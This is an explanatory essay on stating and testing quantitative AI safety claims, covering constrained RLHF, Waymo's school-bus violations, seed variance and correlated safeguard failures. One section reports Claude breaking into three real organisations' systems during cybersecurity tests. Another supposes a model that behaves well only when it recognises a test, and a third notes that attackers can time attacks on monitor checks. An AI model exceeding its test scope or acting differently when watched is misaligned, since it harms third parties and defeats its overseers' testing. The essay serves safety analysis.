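Developers often measure safety separately from the return. They give each episode a cost as well, and look for the policy with the highest return among those that stay within a limit on cost. The table applies three forms of this limit to a warehouse robot that is allowed to cause up to $10 of damage per episode.

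| Damage | Average at most $10 | At most $10 in 95% of episodes | At most $10 in every episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 in every episode | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| $12 in half of episodes, otherwise none | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| $900 in 1% of episodes, otherwise none | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| $9,000 in 1% of episodes, otherwise none | Fails | Passes | Fails |

A limit on the average damage permits some risks that a limit on the probability of damage forbids, and vice versa. A cautious developer could impose both limits, or limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the damage.

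A limit on average damage gives some protection against rare disasters, as long as damage is never negative. If the average is at most $10, no more than 1% of episodes can cause damage of $1,000 or more, because those episodes alone would otherwise push the average over the limit.

Tests with no violations can support the claim that a limit holds in 95% of episodes, but not that it holds in every episode. To support the stronger claim, a developer needs an argument about the design, such as that the motor is too weak to break anything or that a separate program blocks forbidden actions.

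### How safe responses can pay for dangerous ones

In language-model training, costs can be negative, so a limit on the average cost no longer protects against rare disasters. Some developers train a cost model that gives unsafe responses positive scores and safe responses negative ones, then maximise helpfulness while keeping the average score at or below zero.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting problem "safety compensation". In its example, a model gives a safe response that scores −10 and an unsafe one that scores +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint. An extremely safe answer to a question about gardening can thus offset a harmful answer to a question about weapons. Peng and colleagues also started training from a model that met the average constraint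 while nearly half its responses were unsafe, and further training under that constraint made it no safer.

To fix this, they replace every negative score with zero before averaging. The scores −10 and +5 become 0 and 5, which average 2.5. The average can then be zero only if no response is unsafe. During training, responses that the cost model rates as safe are scored only on helpfulness. Those it rates as unsafe also receive a penalty, whose weight rises while violations continue, up to a fixed maximum.

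The table compares this method, RePO, with two that limit the average cost. SafeRLHF adjusts the weight of the penalty during training, and SACPO trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other. The starting models are small (7 billion and 3 billion parameters).

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
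| Alpaca-7B | SafeRLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SafeRLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with SafeRLHF is the clearest case of safe responses offsetting unsafe ones in an average. Its average cost is well below zero, but the same cost model classifies 23% of its responses as unsafe.

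RePO did best on every measure of safety in the table, but it falls well short of its own target. On Alpaca-7B, it left about 4% of responses unsafe according to the cost model and 28% according to GPT-4. The two judges scored responses to different sets of prompts, which explains some of the gap. The cost model also guided the training, so the trained model may have learned to produce responses that score well without being safe. Even a perfect result would cover only the prompts in the data.

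Using several constraints also limits compensation. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), which introduces SACPO, describes a version with a separate safety score and threshold for each kind of harm. A model then can't make up for bad medical advice by being more polite. But within each kind of harm, the constraint is still an average over prompts and responses, so good medical answers can offset a dangerous one.

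*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also replaces negative values with zero, but only after averaging. For costs of −10 and +5 and a threshold of zero, the order makes all the difference:

| Order of steps | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average first, then replace negatives | max(−2.5, 0) | 0 |
| Replace negatives first, then average | (0 + 5) / 2 | 2.5 |

The paper says it deliberately keeps the constraint on the average, because enforcing safety for each response would require a worst case over all possible responses and lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". That is a fair objection to training on the single worst response, which may be an outlier or a mistake by the cost model. It applies less to RePO, which averages the violations. The drawback of averaging is that RePO's penalty for a very rare violation is small, and with a cap on the penalty's weight, a large enough gain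 in helpfulness can outweigh it.

### Waymo's crash record and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has one of the best-documented average safety records of any AI system. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas.

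| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The company calculated these figures itself, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to police, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

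During the 2025 school year, Waymo's self-driving cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. American drivers have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, since children may be crossing. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus on September 22 and then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

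Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo updated the software on November 17 and believed the cars now did better than human drivers in these situations. The school district in Austin, Texas, told the regulator about five more incidents that month, after Waymo had said the problem was fixed. In December Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. The US transport safety board, the NTSB, is investigating a further incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, and similar ones.

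*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that on November 9 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has had no citation over a school bus since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police don't issue a citation for every violation.

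The problem couldn't have shown up in the crash record, because passing a bus without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash. Good Morning America noted at the time of the recall that nobody had reported an injury in these incidents. Even injuries might have been hard to spot in the average. At Waymo's rates, its cars had about 182 injury crashes, compared with an expected 1,023 for human drivers. If each of the 25 violations had injured a child, the total would have risen to about 207, and the reduction relative to human drivers would have fallen from 82% to 80%.

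Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with 58 for human drivers. Twenty-five more such crashes would have cut the reduction relative to human drivers from 95% to about 52%. A separate count of the worst outcomes is therefore much more sensitive to a concentrated failure, but it can reveal one only after people have been badly hurt.

Breaking the average down by city doesn't help much either. In Austin, where the schools recorded 19 violations, Waymo's cars had 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, slightly better than the 82% for all cities. (The insurers' institute had earlier found 4% more crashes in Austin, from a small sample.) It would be more relevant to divide the data by situation and measure violations per stopped bus. The reports don't include the number of stopped buses the cars encountered, so nobody can use them to calculate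 that rate or check the comparison with human drivers. Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a violation to support a claim of fewer than one violation per thousand stopped buses.

The averages are still the right figures for a passenger who wants to know the risk of injury on a typical trip. A parent whose child takes the school bus in Austin is asking about one situation, in which every car with the same software tends to make the same mistake.

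### Time, training runs and episodes

Researchers who publish a training method need to know how much results vary between training runs, because they have to make claims about models that other people will train with it later. A driverless car company, by contrast, can watch its fleet and correct the software.

In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) measure variation separately on three axes. On each axis they report dispersion (the width of the middle half of the results) and risk (measured by CVaR).

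| Axis | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Time within one training run | Width of the fluctuations in performance | Average of the worst drops, both from one test to the next and from the best result so far |
| Training runs | Width of the middle half of the runs | Average of the worst runs |
| Rollouts (episodes of one finished policy) | Width of the middle half of the episodes | Average of the worst episodes |

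Dispersion leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, so it can be zero even when one run in ten is a disaster. CVaR is included to detect such runs.

Chan and colleagues tested five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 training runs per task, and four others on 60 Atari games, with five runs per game. Among the robot algorithms, SAC and TD3 had the best median performance and were about equally good. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure during training. After training, however, both algorithms' policies were relatively unreliable from episode to episode compared with their rivals' policies. Reliability on one axis is therefore a poor guide to reliability on another. The Atari results on risk between runs are weak evidence, because the worst 20% of five runs is a single run.

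Performance can vary during a training run, which matters when deciding where to stop. Tessler, Merlis and Mannor (2019), in *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates*, plotted individual TD3 runs without the usual smoothing. On a task where a robot balances a pole, runs reached the maximum score of 1,000 and then collapsed at a later test. Smoothing averages over neighbouring tests, which makes such collapses look like small dips. Tessler and colleagues reduced the collapses by adopting a new version of the policy only when a statistical test suggested, with 80% to 90% confidence, that it was better than the current one. A safety claim based on test results should therefore specify which saved version of the model was tested, because another hour of training can make the results out of date.

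In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) applied these measures to agents trained to protect simulated computer networks from an intruder. They compared detailed rewards, which penalise every compromised machine at every step, with sparse rewards, which apply only in the best or worst situations. They ran each set-up 25 times, tested each finished policy for 1,000 episodes, and calculated CVaR over the worst 5%.

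In the simpler of the two simulators, agents did best with a sparse reward of +1 when no machine was compromised and −1 when all of them were. Detailed rewards made performance fluctuate about ten times as much during training. But stable training alone does not show that agents are safe. A reward with only the −1 also produced very stable training, yet its agents let more machines be compromised than agents trained with any other reward.

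Bates and colleagues also changed what counts as a failure. The usual score counts compromised machines only at the end of each step, so it misses any machine that the intruder takes over and the agent restores within the same step, however many runs are averaged. Their score also counts compromised machines during the step and uses the higher of the two counts. In one of their illustrations, this gives three compromised machines instead of two.

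### Variation between seeds in language models

Language models from different training runs can behave differently even when they score about the same on standard tests. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in random details such as the order of the training examples. On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested the models on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

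BERT is tiny by current standards, and this test measured grammar, not harmful behaviour. The likely cause of the result is that the training data determined how the models handled ordinary sentences but left their handling of unusual ones to chance. But safety training also leaves models' behaviour undetermined in many unusual situations, which gives some reason to expect models from different seeds to agree on ordinary harmful requests and disagree on rare ones.

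Direct evidence about the largest models is hard to get because a full training run costs too much to repeat dozens of times. Developers can more easily repeat the last stage, such as safety training, from the same starting model, but this measures only the variation that the last stage adds. If the danger comes from an earlier stage, all the repeats will share it, and their similarity will be falsely reassuring.

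### Claims about a method and claims about a model

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains one model with either of two procedures, Constant or Lottery, and deploys it for 10,000 episodes. Constant always produces a model that fails in 0.1% of episodes. In 99 runs out of 100, Lottery produces a model that never fails, and in the remaining run it produces one that fails in 10% of episodes.

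| | Constant | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Failures expected, averaged over runs | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no failures at all | 0.005% | 99% |
| Most common outcome | About 10 failures | No failures |
| Outcome in the worst 1% of runs | About 10 failures, as in any run | About 1,000 failures |

Constant is safer if a thousand failures together would be ruinous. Dispersion between runs is zero for both procedures, because the middle half of Lottery's runs are all perfect. But CVaR over the worst 1% of runs differs, with a failure rate of 0.1% for Constant and 10% for Lottery.

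Testing the finished model changes the comparison, and a developer who tests carefully might prefer Lottery, provided that the model's failures show up in tests. A bad Lottery model has a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 episodes without a failure. After 50 clean episodes, the chance that the developer has a bad model falls from 1% to about 0.005%. The developer can discard any model that fails and train another, and will almost certainly end up with one that never fails. With Constant, retraining cannot get the failure rate below 0.1%.

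The advantage disappears if a bad model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The 50 clean episodes then provide no information, and the chance of a bad model stays at 1%. In that case the developer has to rely on knowledge of the procedure, which is much more expensive to obtain. It takes about 300 independent training runs, all of them good, to support a claim that fewer than 1% of runs go wrong, and the developer also needs some way to recognise a bad one. Smaller experiments leave a great deal open:

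| Training runs, all good | 95% upper limit on the share of bad runs |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Good results from five seeds don't rule out that the method fails in a third of runs. They may still describe those five models accurately if the researchers tested each one for long enough.

A claim about one model needs different data from a claim about the method that trained it. "This model fails in fewer than 0.1% of episodes" holds the training run fixed, and 3,000 independent episodes from that model without a failure would support it. "This method produces models that fail in fewer than 0.1% of episodes" also needs a quantifier for training runs, such as "on average", "in 99% of runs" or "in every run". Even a million episodes from one model would not show how the failure rate varies between training runs.

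A developer who keeps releasing new models needs both kinds of claim. If Lottery's bad models can pass the tests, and the developer trains and releases a new model every month with a 1% chance that each is bad, the chance of releasing at least one bad model within five years is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%.

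## Repeated use and layered safeguards: methods from reliability engineering

One serious failure in a million episodes sounds safe, but a popular agent can get through a million episodes in a day. If the episodes are independent, the risk grows like this:

| Episodes | Failures expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
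| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

The same calculation can also give the failure rate needed to meet a target. A developer who wants at most a 1% chance of any such failure in 10 million episodes needs a rate of about one in a billion per episode.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that critical systems on civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. At that rate, a given system would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once over the 30-year life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

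A failure rate also needs a unit. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight-control program that processes ten inputs a second. A ten-hour flight involves 360,000 inputs, so a limit of one failure per billion flights means about three failures per million billion inputs. If an agent takes 200 actions per episode, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, about one episode in 5,000 has a disaster.

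Littlewood and Strigini point out that flight-control failures are most likely to affect safety at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. Similarly, if an agent's main danger is sending money to the wrong account, the natural measure is a rate per payment.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, as before. The chance of success on every try is

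p^k

With p = 90% and four independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 99.99%, and the chance that all four succeed is 66%. The first figure matters to a programmer who can check four suggestions and keep one that works, and the second to a company whose agent handles four refunds without supervision.

In safety tests, a model's chance of staying safe on all k tries is 100% minus the best-of-k attack success rate (ASR), because the model stays safe on all of them exactly when every attack fails.

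*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between how often models answer correctly once and how often they do so repeatedly. It uses questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of the exam's 136 question families has an original and three close variants. The researchers collected six answers to every question from each of 18 models, then estimated the chance that 16 answers, four to each question in a family, would all be correct.

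Occasional mistakes lower this measure sharply. If a model gets five of its six answers to a question right, four answers drawn at random from the six have a one in three chance of all being correct. The last column of the table shows what the 16-answer score would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being correct.

| Model | One answer correct | All 16 correct | All 16, if independent |
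|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single answers but averaged 86% on all 16. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than seven percentage points apart on single answers but 29 apart on all 16.

The models did better than the last column because their mistakes cluster on certain questions. On average, about half of the lost score came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right. Asking again and taking a majority vote could help only with the questions it sometimes got right.

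A mistake on one question was only weak evidence that the model would fail its variants. Among the 12 best models, most families of variants with any mistake had mistakes on just one question. As in the tests with reworded harmful queries, a good result on one wording is limited evidence about another.

The exam exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. People also made mistakes on the original questions. Individuals answered correctly 91% of the time, and all four people who tried a question got it right for 63% of the questions. The exam therefore doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models.

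### Keeping safety out of an overall score

To test whether agents succeed repeatedly at the same task, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Where they could, they set the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the choice of words. The agents still often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on another.

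Their measure of consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, and four score 0.36. Five failures also score 1, so a consistent agent isn't necessarily a good one. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly despite large gains in accuracy.

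That overall score averages consistency, robustness to changes such as reworded instructions, and predictability, which is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Rabanser and colleagues also measure safety but leave it out of the average. They call safety violations a "tail phenomenon" and argue that averaging would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

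A calculation shows how well it would hide. Their safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

where the most severe violations count as 1. The agent in their example scores 0.99. If its other three scores are all 0.8, adding safety as a fourth part gives an average of 0.8475, compared with 0.85 for an agent that never does any harm. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat any drop in safety as the breach of a hard limit.

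The safety score is still an average. An agent that commits a minor violation with a severity of 0.25 in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99. A buyer therefore needs the frequency and severity separately, and Rabanser and colleagues report both. The newest models committed far fewer violations than older ones, and the most common kind was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But the customer-service test has only 130 runs per model, so by the rule of three, a model with no violations in the test could still commit them in about 2% of runs.

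### Three intrusions in 141,006 test runs

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open.

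The review covered 141,006 runs, and six of them, or one in 23,500, involved an intrusion. Four of the six attacked the same organisation in the same scenario, so it may be fairer to count three incidents, or one in 47,000 runs. Even if the three were independent, so few incidents give a wide 95% interval, from about one in 230,000 to one in 16,000.

One confirmed intrusion refutes the claim that Claude never attacks real systems during a test, whatever these rates are and however many clean runs follow. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly says in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that the two companies' disclosures don't establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is "no longer hypothetical".

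The rate is also hard to apply elsewhere. The 141,006 runs are those in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but in most of them it may have had no reason to look beyond the test environment. In two of the three incidents, Claude turned to the internet after it had trouble reaching its intended target. The rate among runs with that problem could be far higher than one in 23,500, but Anthropic doesn't say how many runs had it.

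A count of runs also doesn't measure severity. In one run, Claude published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the four runs against one organisation, it obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of production data. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything, so a count based on victims' complaints would have been zero.

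### What testing without a failure supports

Littlewood and Strigini asked how much a clean record says about the future. Let a system fail at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, and let it run for t0 hours without a failure. If every value of λ seemed equally plausible beforehand, the clean record gives each value a weight proportional to e^(−λ × t0). The chance of surviving another t hours at a given rate is e^(−λ × t), and its weighted average over all rates is

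t0 / (t0 + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of no failure is 99% over the next ten hours, 50% over the next 1,000 and 10% over the next 9,000. A test without failures therefore supports good odds only for a period much shorter than the test.

Stronger conclusions require other evidence. In one of their examples, someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only 1,000, must believe in those odds before the test starts. A developer can get only limited support from a training method that has always produced safe models. If all n earlier products were good, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the next one is good is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 91% after nine good models.

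Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control program that engineers corrected after every failure. The total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. The common faults surface early, and each remaining fault contributes little to the failure rate. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester would restart the count of failure-free testing after each fix. For an AI developer, this would mean starting again after every new round of training.

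Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that should fail on no more than one ten-hour flight in a billion. The expected wait for a failure is more than a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They concluded that testing can't establish failure rates this low for flight software.

Language models are easier to test because developers can run thousands of copies at once. If 10,000 copies each complete an episode every five minutes, then by the rule of three they would need to run for about 25 hours without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million episodes, and for nearly three years to support a claim that it is below one in a billion. The developer would probably run out of realistic and sufficiently different situations to test long before then.

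Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two possibilities: the model's harm rate is p, or it is half of p. A clean result on n independent prompts multiplies the odds of the worse possibility by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

The table applies this to a test with 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark. The third column starts from even odds.

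| Worse harm rate, p | Chance that a model with this rate passes | Chance of the worse rate after a clean result | Clean prompts needed to cut its odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 49% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 49.9% | 460,514 |

The same test is strong evidence about a harm that occurs 1% of the time and almost worthless for one that occurs 0.001% of the time. The choice of half as the better rate isn't crucial, because the numbers in the last column would fall only by about half if the alternative were a perfectly safe model.

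A clean result is even weaker evidence when the prompts are similar. If a benchmark has 25 prompts from each template, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts provide only about as much evidence as 150 independent ones.

Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as a practical maximum, which would make the last row impractical to test. Automated tests can be larger, but Angell and colleagues collected their three million outputs per model from only 313 queries, so the outputs were far from three million independent trials.

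Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful output, but this depends on the question. When testers use 520 prompts to judge which of two rates of harmful output is more likely, they expect about five harmful outputs at the worse rate of 1% and between two and three at the better rate. Seeing only one therefore also favours the better rate, though less strongly than seeing none. If the question is whether the model can produce the harmful output at all, one confirmed example is enough to show that it can.

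Skilled testers can learn more from far fewer trials. If a red team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, a single failed campaign cuts the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. Kaur calculates that about 4,400 clean prompts would provide as much evidence about a 0.1% harm rate. But if the team would break the acceptable model 85% of the time, a failed campaign cuts the chance only to 40%. The attack success rate (ASR) on unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so that rate alone isn't enough to determine how informative a failed campaign is.

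These percentages are invented. Real ones are hard to get because testers would have to try the same procedure on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur writes that developers almost never report the results of such tests. The sample size is also easy to overstate. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has completed only one trial. A second trial requires a fresh start, with a different expert or at least nothing carried over from the first.

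### Risks that rise between checks

Some safeguards can break without anyone noticing. If a monitor breaks at a rate of λ per hour, and engineers check it every T hours and repair it if necessary, the chance that it is broken t hours after a check is about λt, as long as λt is small. This chance rises steadily from zero just after a check to about λT just before the next one, so its average is about λT/2.

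If a monitor breaks once in 10,000 hours on average and is checked every 30 days (720 hours), the chance that it is broken averages about 3.6% and peaks at about 7.2% just before each check. The average is appropriate for accidents that are equally likely at any time. A claim about attackers should use the peak, because an attacker who knows the schedule can wait until just before a check.

A second monitor with the same breakdown rate helps, but the size of the benefit depends on the schedule. In this table, the two monitors break down independently.

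| Schedule | Both broken, on average | Both broken, at the worst moment |
|---|---|---|
| Both checked on the same day | 0.17% | 0.52% |
| Checks 15 days apart | 0.11% | 0.26% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.13%, which is wrong for both schedules. When engineers check both monitors on the same day, both are most likely to be broken at the end of the month, so the average of (λt)² is λ²T²/3, not the λ²T²/4 that comes from multiplying the averages. Moving one check by 15 days halves the peak probability that both are broken, without adding any checks.

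Aviation engineers distinguish average risk, which covers all flights, from specific risk, which is the risk on a particular flight given the condition of the aircraft. If a backup system has an undetected fault on one flight in a thousand, the main system fails on one flight in a million, and a crash requires both, then the average risk of a crash is one in a billion per flight. On a flight with a broken backup, the risk is one in a million, a thousand times higher. An airline that discovers the broken backup before take-off can't use the average risk to justify the flight.

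The intrusion rate from Anthropic's review is also an average risk. Someone about to start a test with an open internet connection needs to know the specific risk in that situation. The earliest intrusions date from April, but nobody noticed the open connection until the July review. A monthly check of the connections might have found the fault much sooner.

### Safeguards that fail on the same inputs

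Developers often place several safeguards in a row, such as a model trained to refuse, a filter on its answers and a monitor that reviews conversations. Harm gets through only if all of them fail. Their average failure rates can be multiplied if the layers fail independently, in which case two layers that each miss 1% of harmful inputs would together miss 0.01%.

Two layers of safeguards may tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose 2% of inputs are difficult, and each layer misses half of those and catches everything else. Each layer has an average failure rate of 1%. If the layers fail independently on difficult inputs, both miss a quarter of them, or 0.5% of all inputs. That is 50 times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying the two average failure rates.

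| Layers | All fail, by multiplying averages | All fail, with the same difficult 2% | All fail, if an attacker sends only difficult inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.25% | 12.5% |

Each extra layer only halves the rate. If some inputs got past every layer of this kind, adding more would not stop them.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived the general rule while studying a method called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions agree on. Eckhardt and Lee write θ(x) for the share of all programmers whose version would fail on input x. Two versions by randomly chosen programmers both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

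chance that both fail = average of θ(x)² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the result of multiplying the layers' failure rates, and the second measures how unevenly difficulty is spread over the inputs. For the two layers above, the terms are 0.01% and 0.49%, for a total of 0.5%. Multiplication is correct only if every input is equally difficult, so it can give the wrong answer even when the programmers never communicate and make their mistakes separately.

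Eckhardt and Lee illustrated the effect with an invented but plausible distribution of difficulty, in which the average version fails on 0.02% of inputs. A majority vote among five versions reduced failures by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if the versions had failed independently. Bringing the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 versions, instead of the five that would be enough if failures were independent. On inputs that more than half of programmers get wrong, adding versions makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

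Layers can also let through fewer requests than multiplying their miss rates predicts. If one filter misses only requests in rare languages and another misses only very long requests in common languages, no request gets past both. For layers of different kinds, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. A developer therefore gains more from adding a layer with different weaknesses than a slightly better copy of an existing one.

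In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

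The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 such tests would be expected if the versions failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two of the tests.

Some pairs failed together much more often than these totals suggest. One version failed on 323 tests, and one version from the other university failed on all of them too. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. Many other pairs never failed together, so an average over pairs would be a poor guide to any particular pair.

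About half of the faults found involved more than one version. Several of these shared faults were natural mistakes. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers.

The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that some critics described their work inaccurately. They had claimed only that the method's benefit may be smaller than independent failures would imply, not that the method is useless. Littlewood and Strigini also interpret the later experiments as showing that separate versions improve reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would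 predict.

Observing no joint failures doesn't show that software versions fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence predicts a joint failure of two given versions about once in 10 billion hours. If joint failures actually happen once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none. An engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of several hundred.

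AI developers can avoid the assumption by testing the second layer on inputs that the first one missed. The chance that both fail is the first layer's failure rate multiplied by the second layer's failure rate on those inputs. In the example with the difficult 2%, a hundred missed inputs would be enough to show that the second layer fails on about half of them instead of 1%. Testing requires far more inputs when both rates are low. To show that the second layer fails on fewer than one in a thousand of the inputs that the first one missed, testers need about 3,000 of them. If the first layer misses one in a thousand, finding that many takes about three million harmful inputs.

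Recent results suggest that difficulty is uneven for AI models too. Kelly and colleagues found that, within a family of questions, different models tend to fail on the same one. In one family, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant. That variant drew 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three questions together drew only 11. The study tested models on easy questions, not layered safeguards, so its results illustrate the mechanism but don't provide a joint failure rate for safeguards. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, mentioned earlier, found that models from different companies also share errors.

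AI has revived interest in N-version programming. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, so people have begun producing many versions of a program from one specification. If one model writes all of them, its habitual mistakes could appear in every version.

Improving each layer separately can also make the layers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for ordinary programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike. Training a filter and a monitor on the same collection of known attacks could cause the same problem, because both would be weakest against attacks missing from the collection.

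Layers can also fail together because they rest on the same assumption. In Anthropic's tests, Claude ran without the filters and monitoring that the company uses for released models. Anthropic considers this safe only if the test environment is properly contained. The prompt also told Claude that it had no internet access, so Claude mistook the real systems it found for part of the exercise. The false belief that Claude had no internet access thus undermined both the containment and Claude's judgement about what it was attacking. Anthropic writes that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

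## Published safety claims with their quantifiers written out

Developers usually make safety claims in a system card, which describes a new model and its tests, or in a broader report on the company's risks. They rarely state the quantifiers, but a reader can often infer them from the definitions and tests used.

### No critical-severity jailbreak

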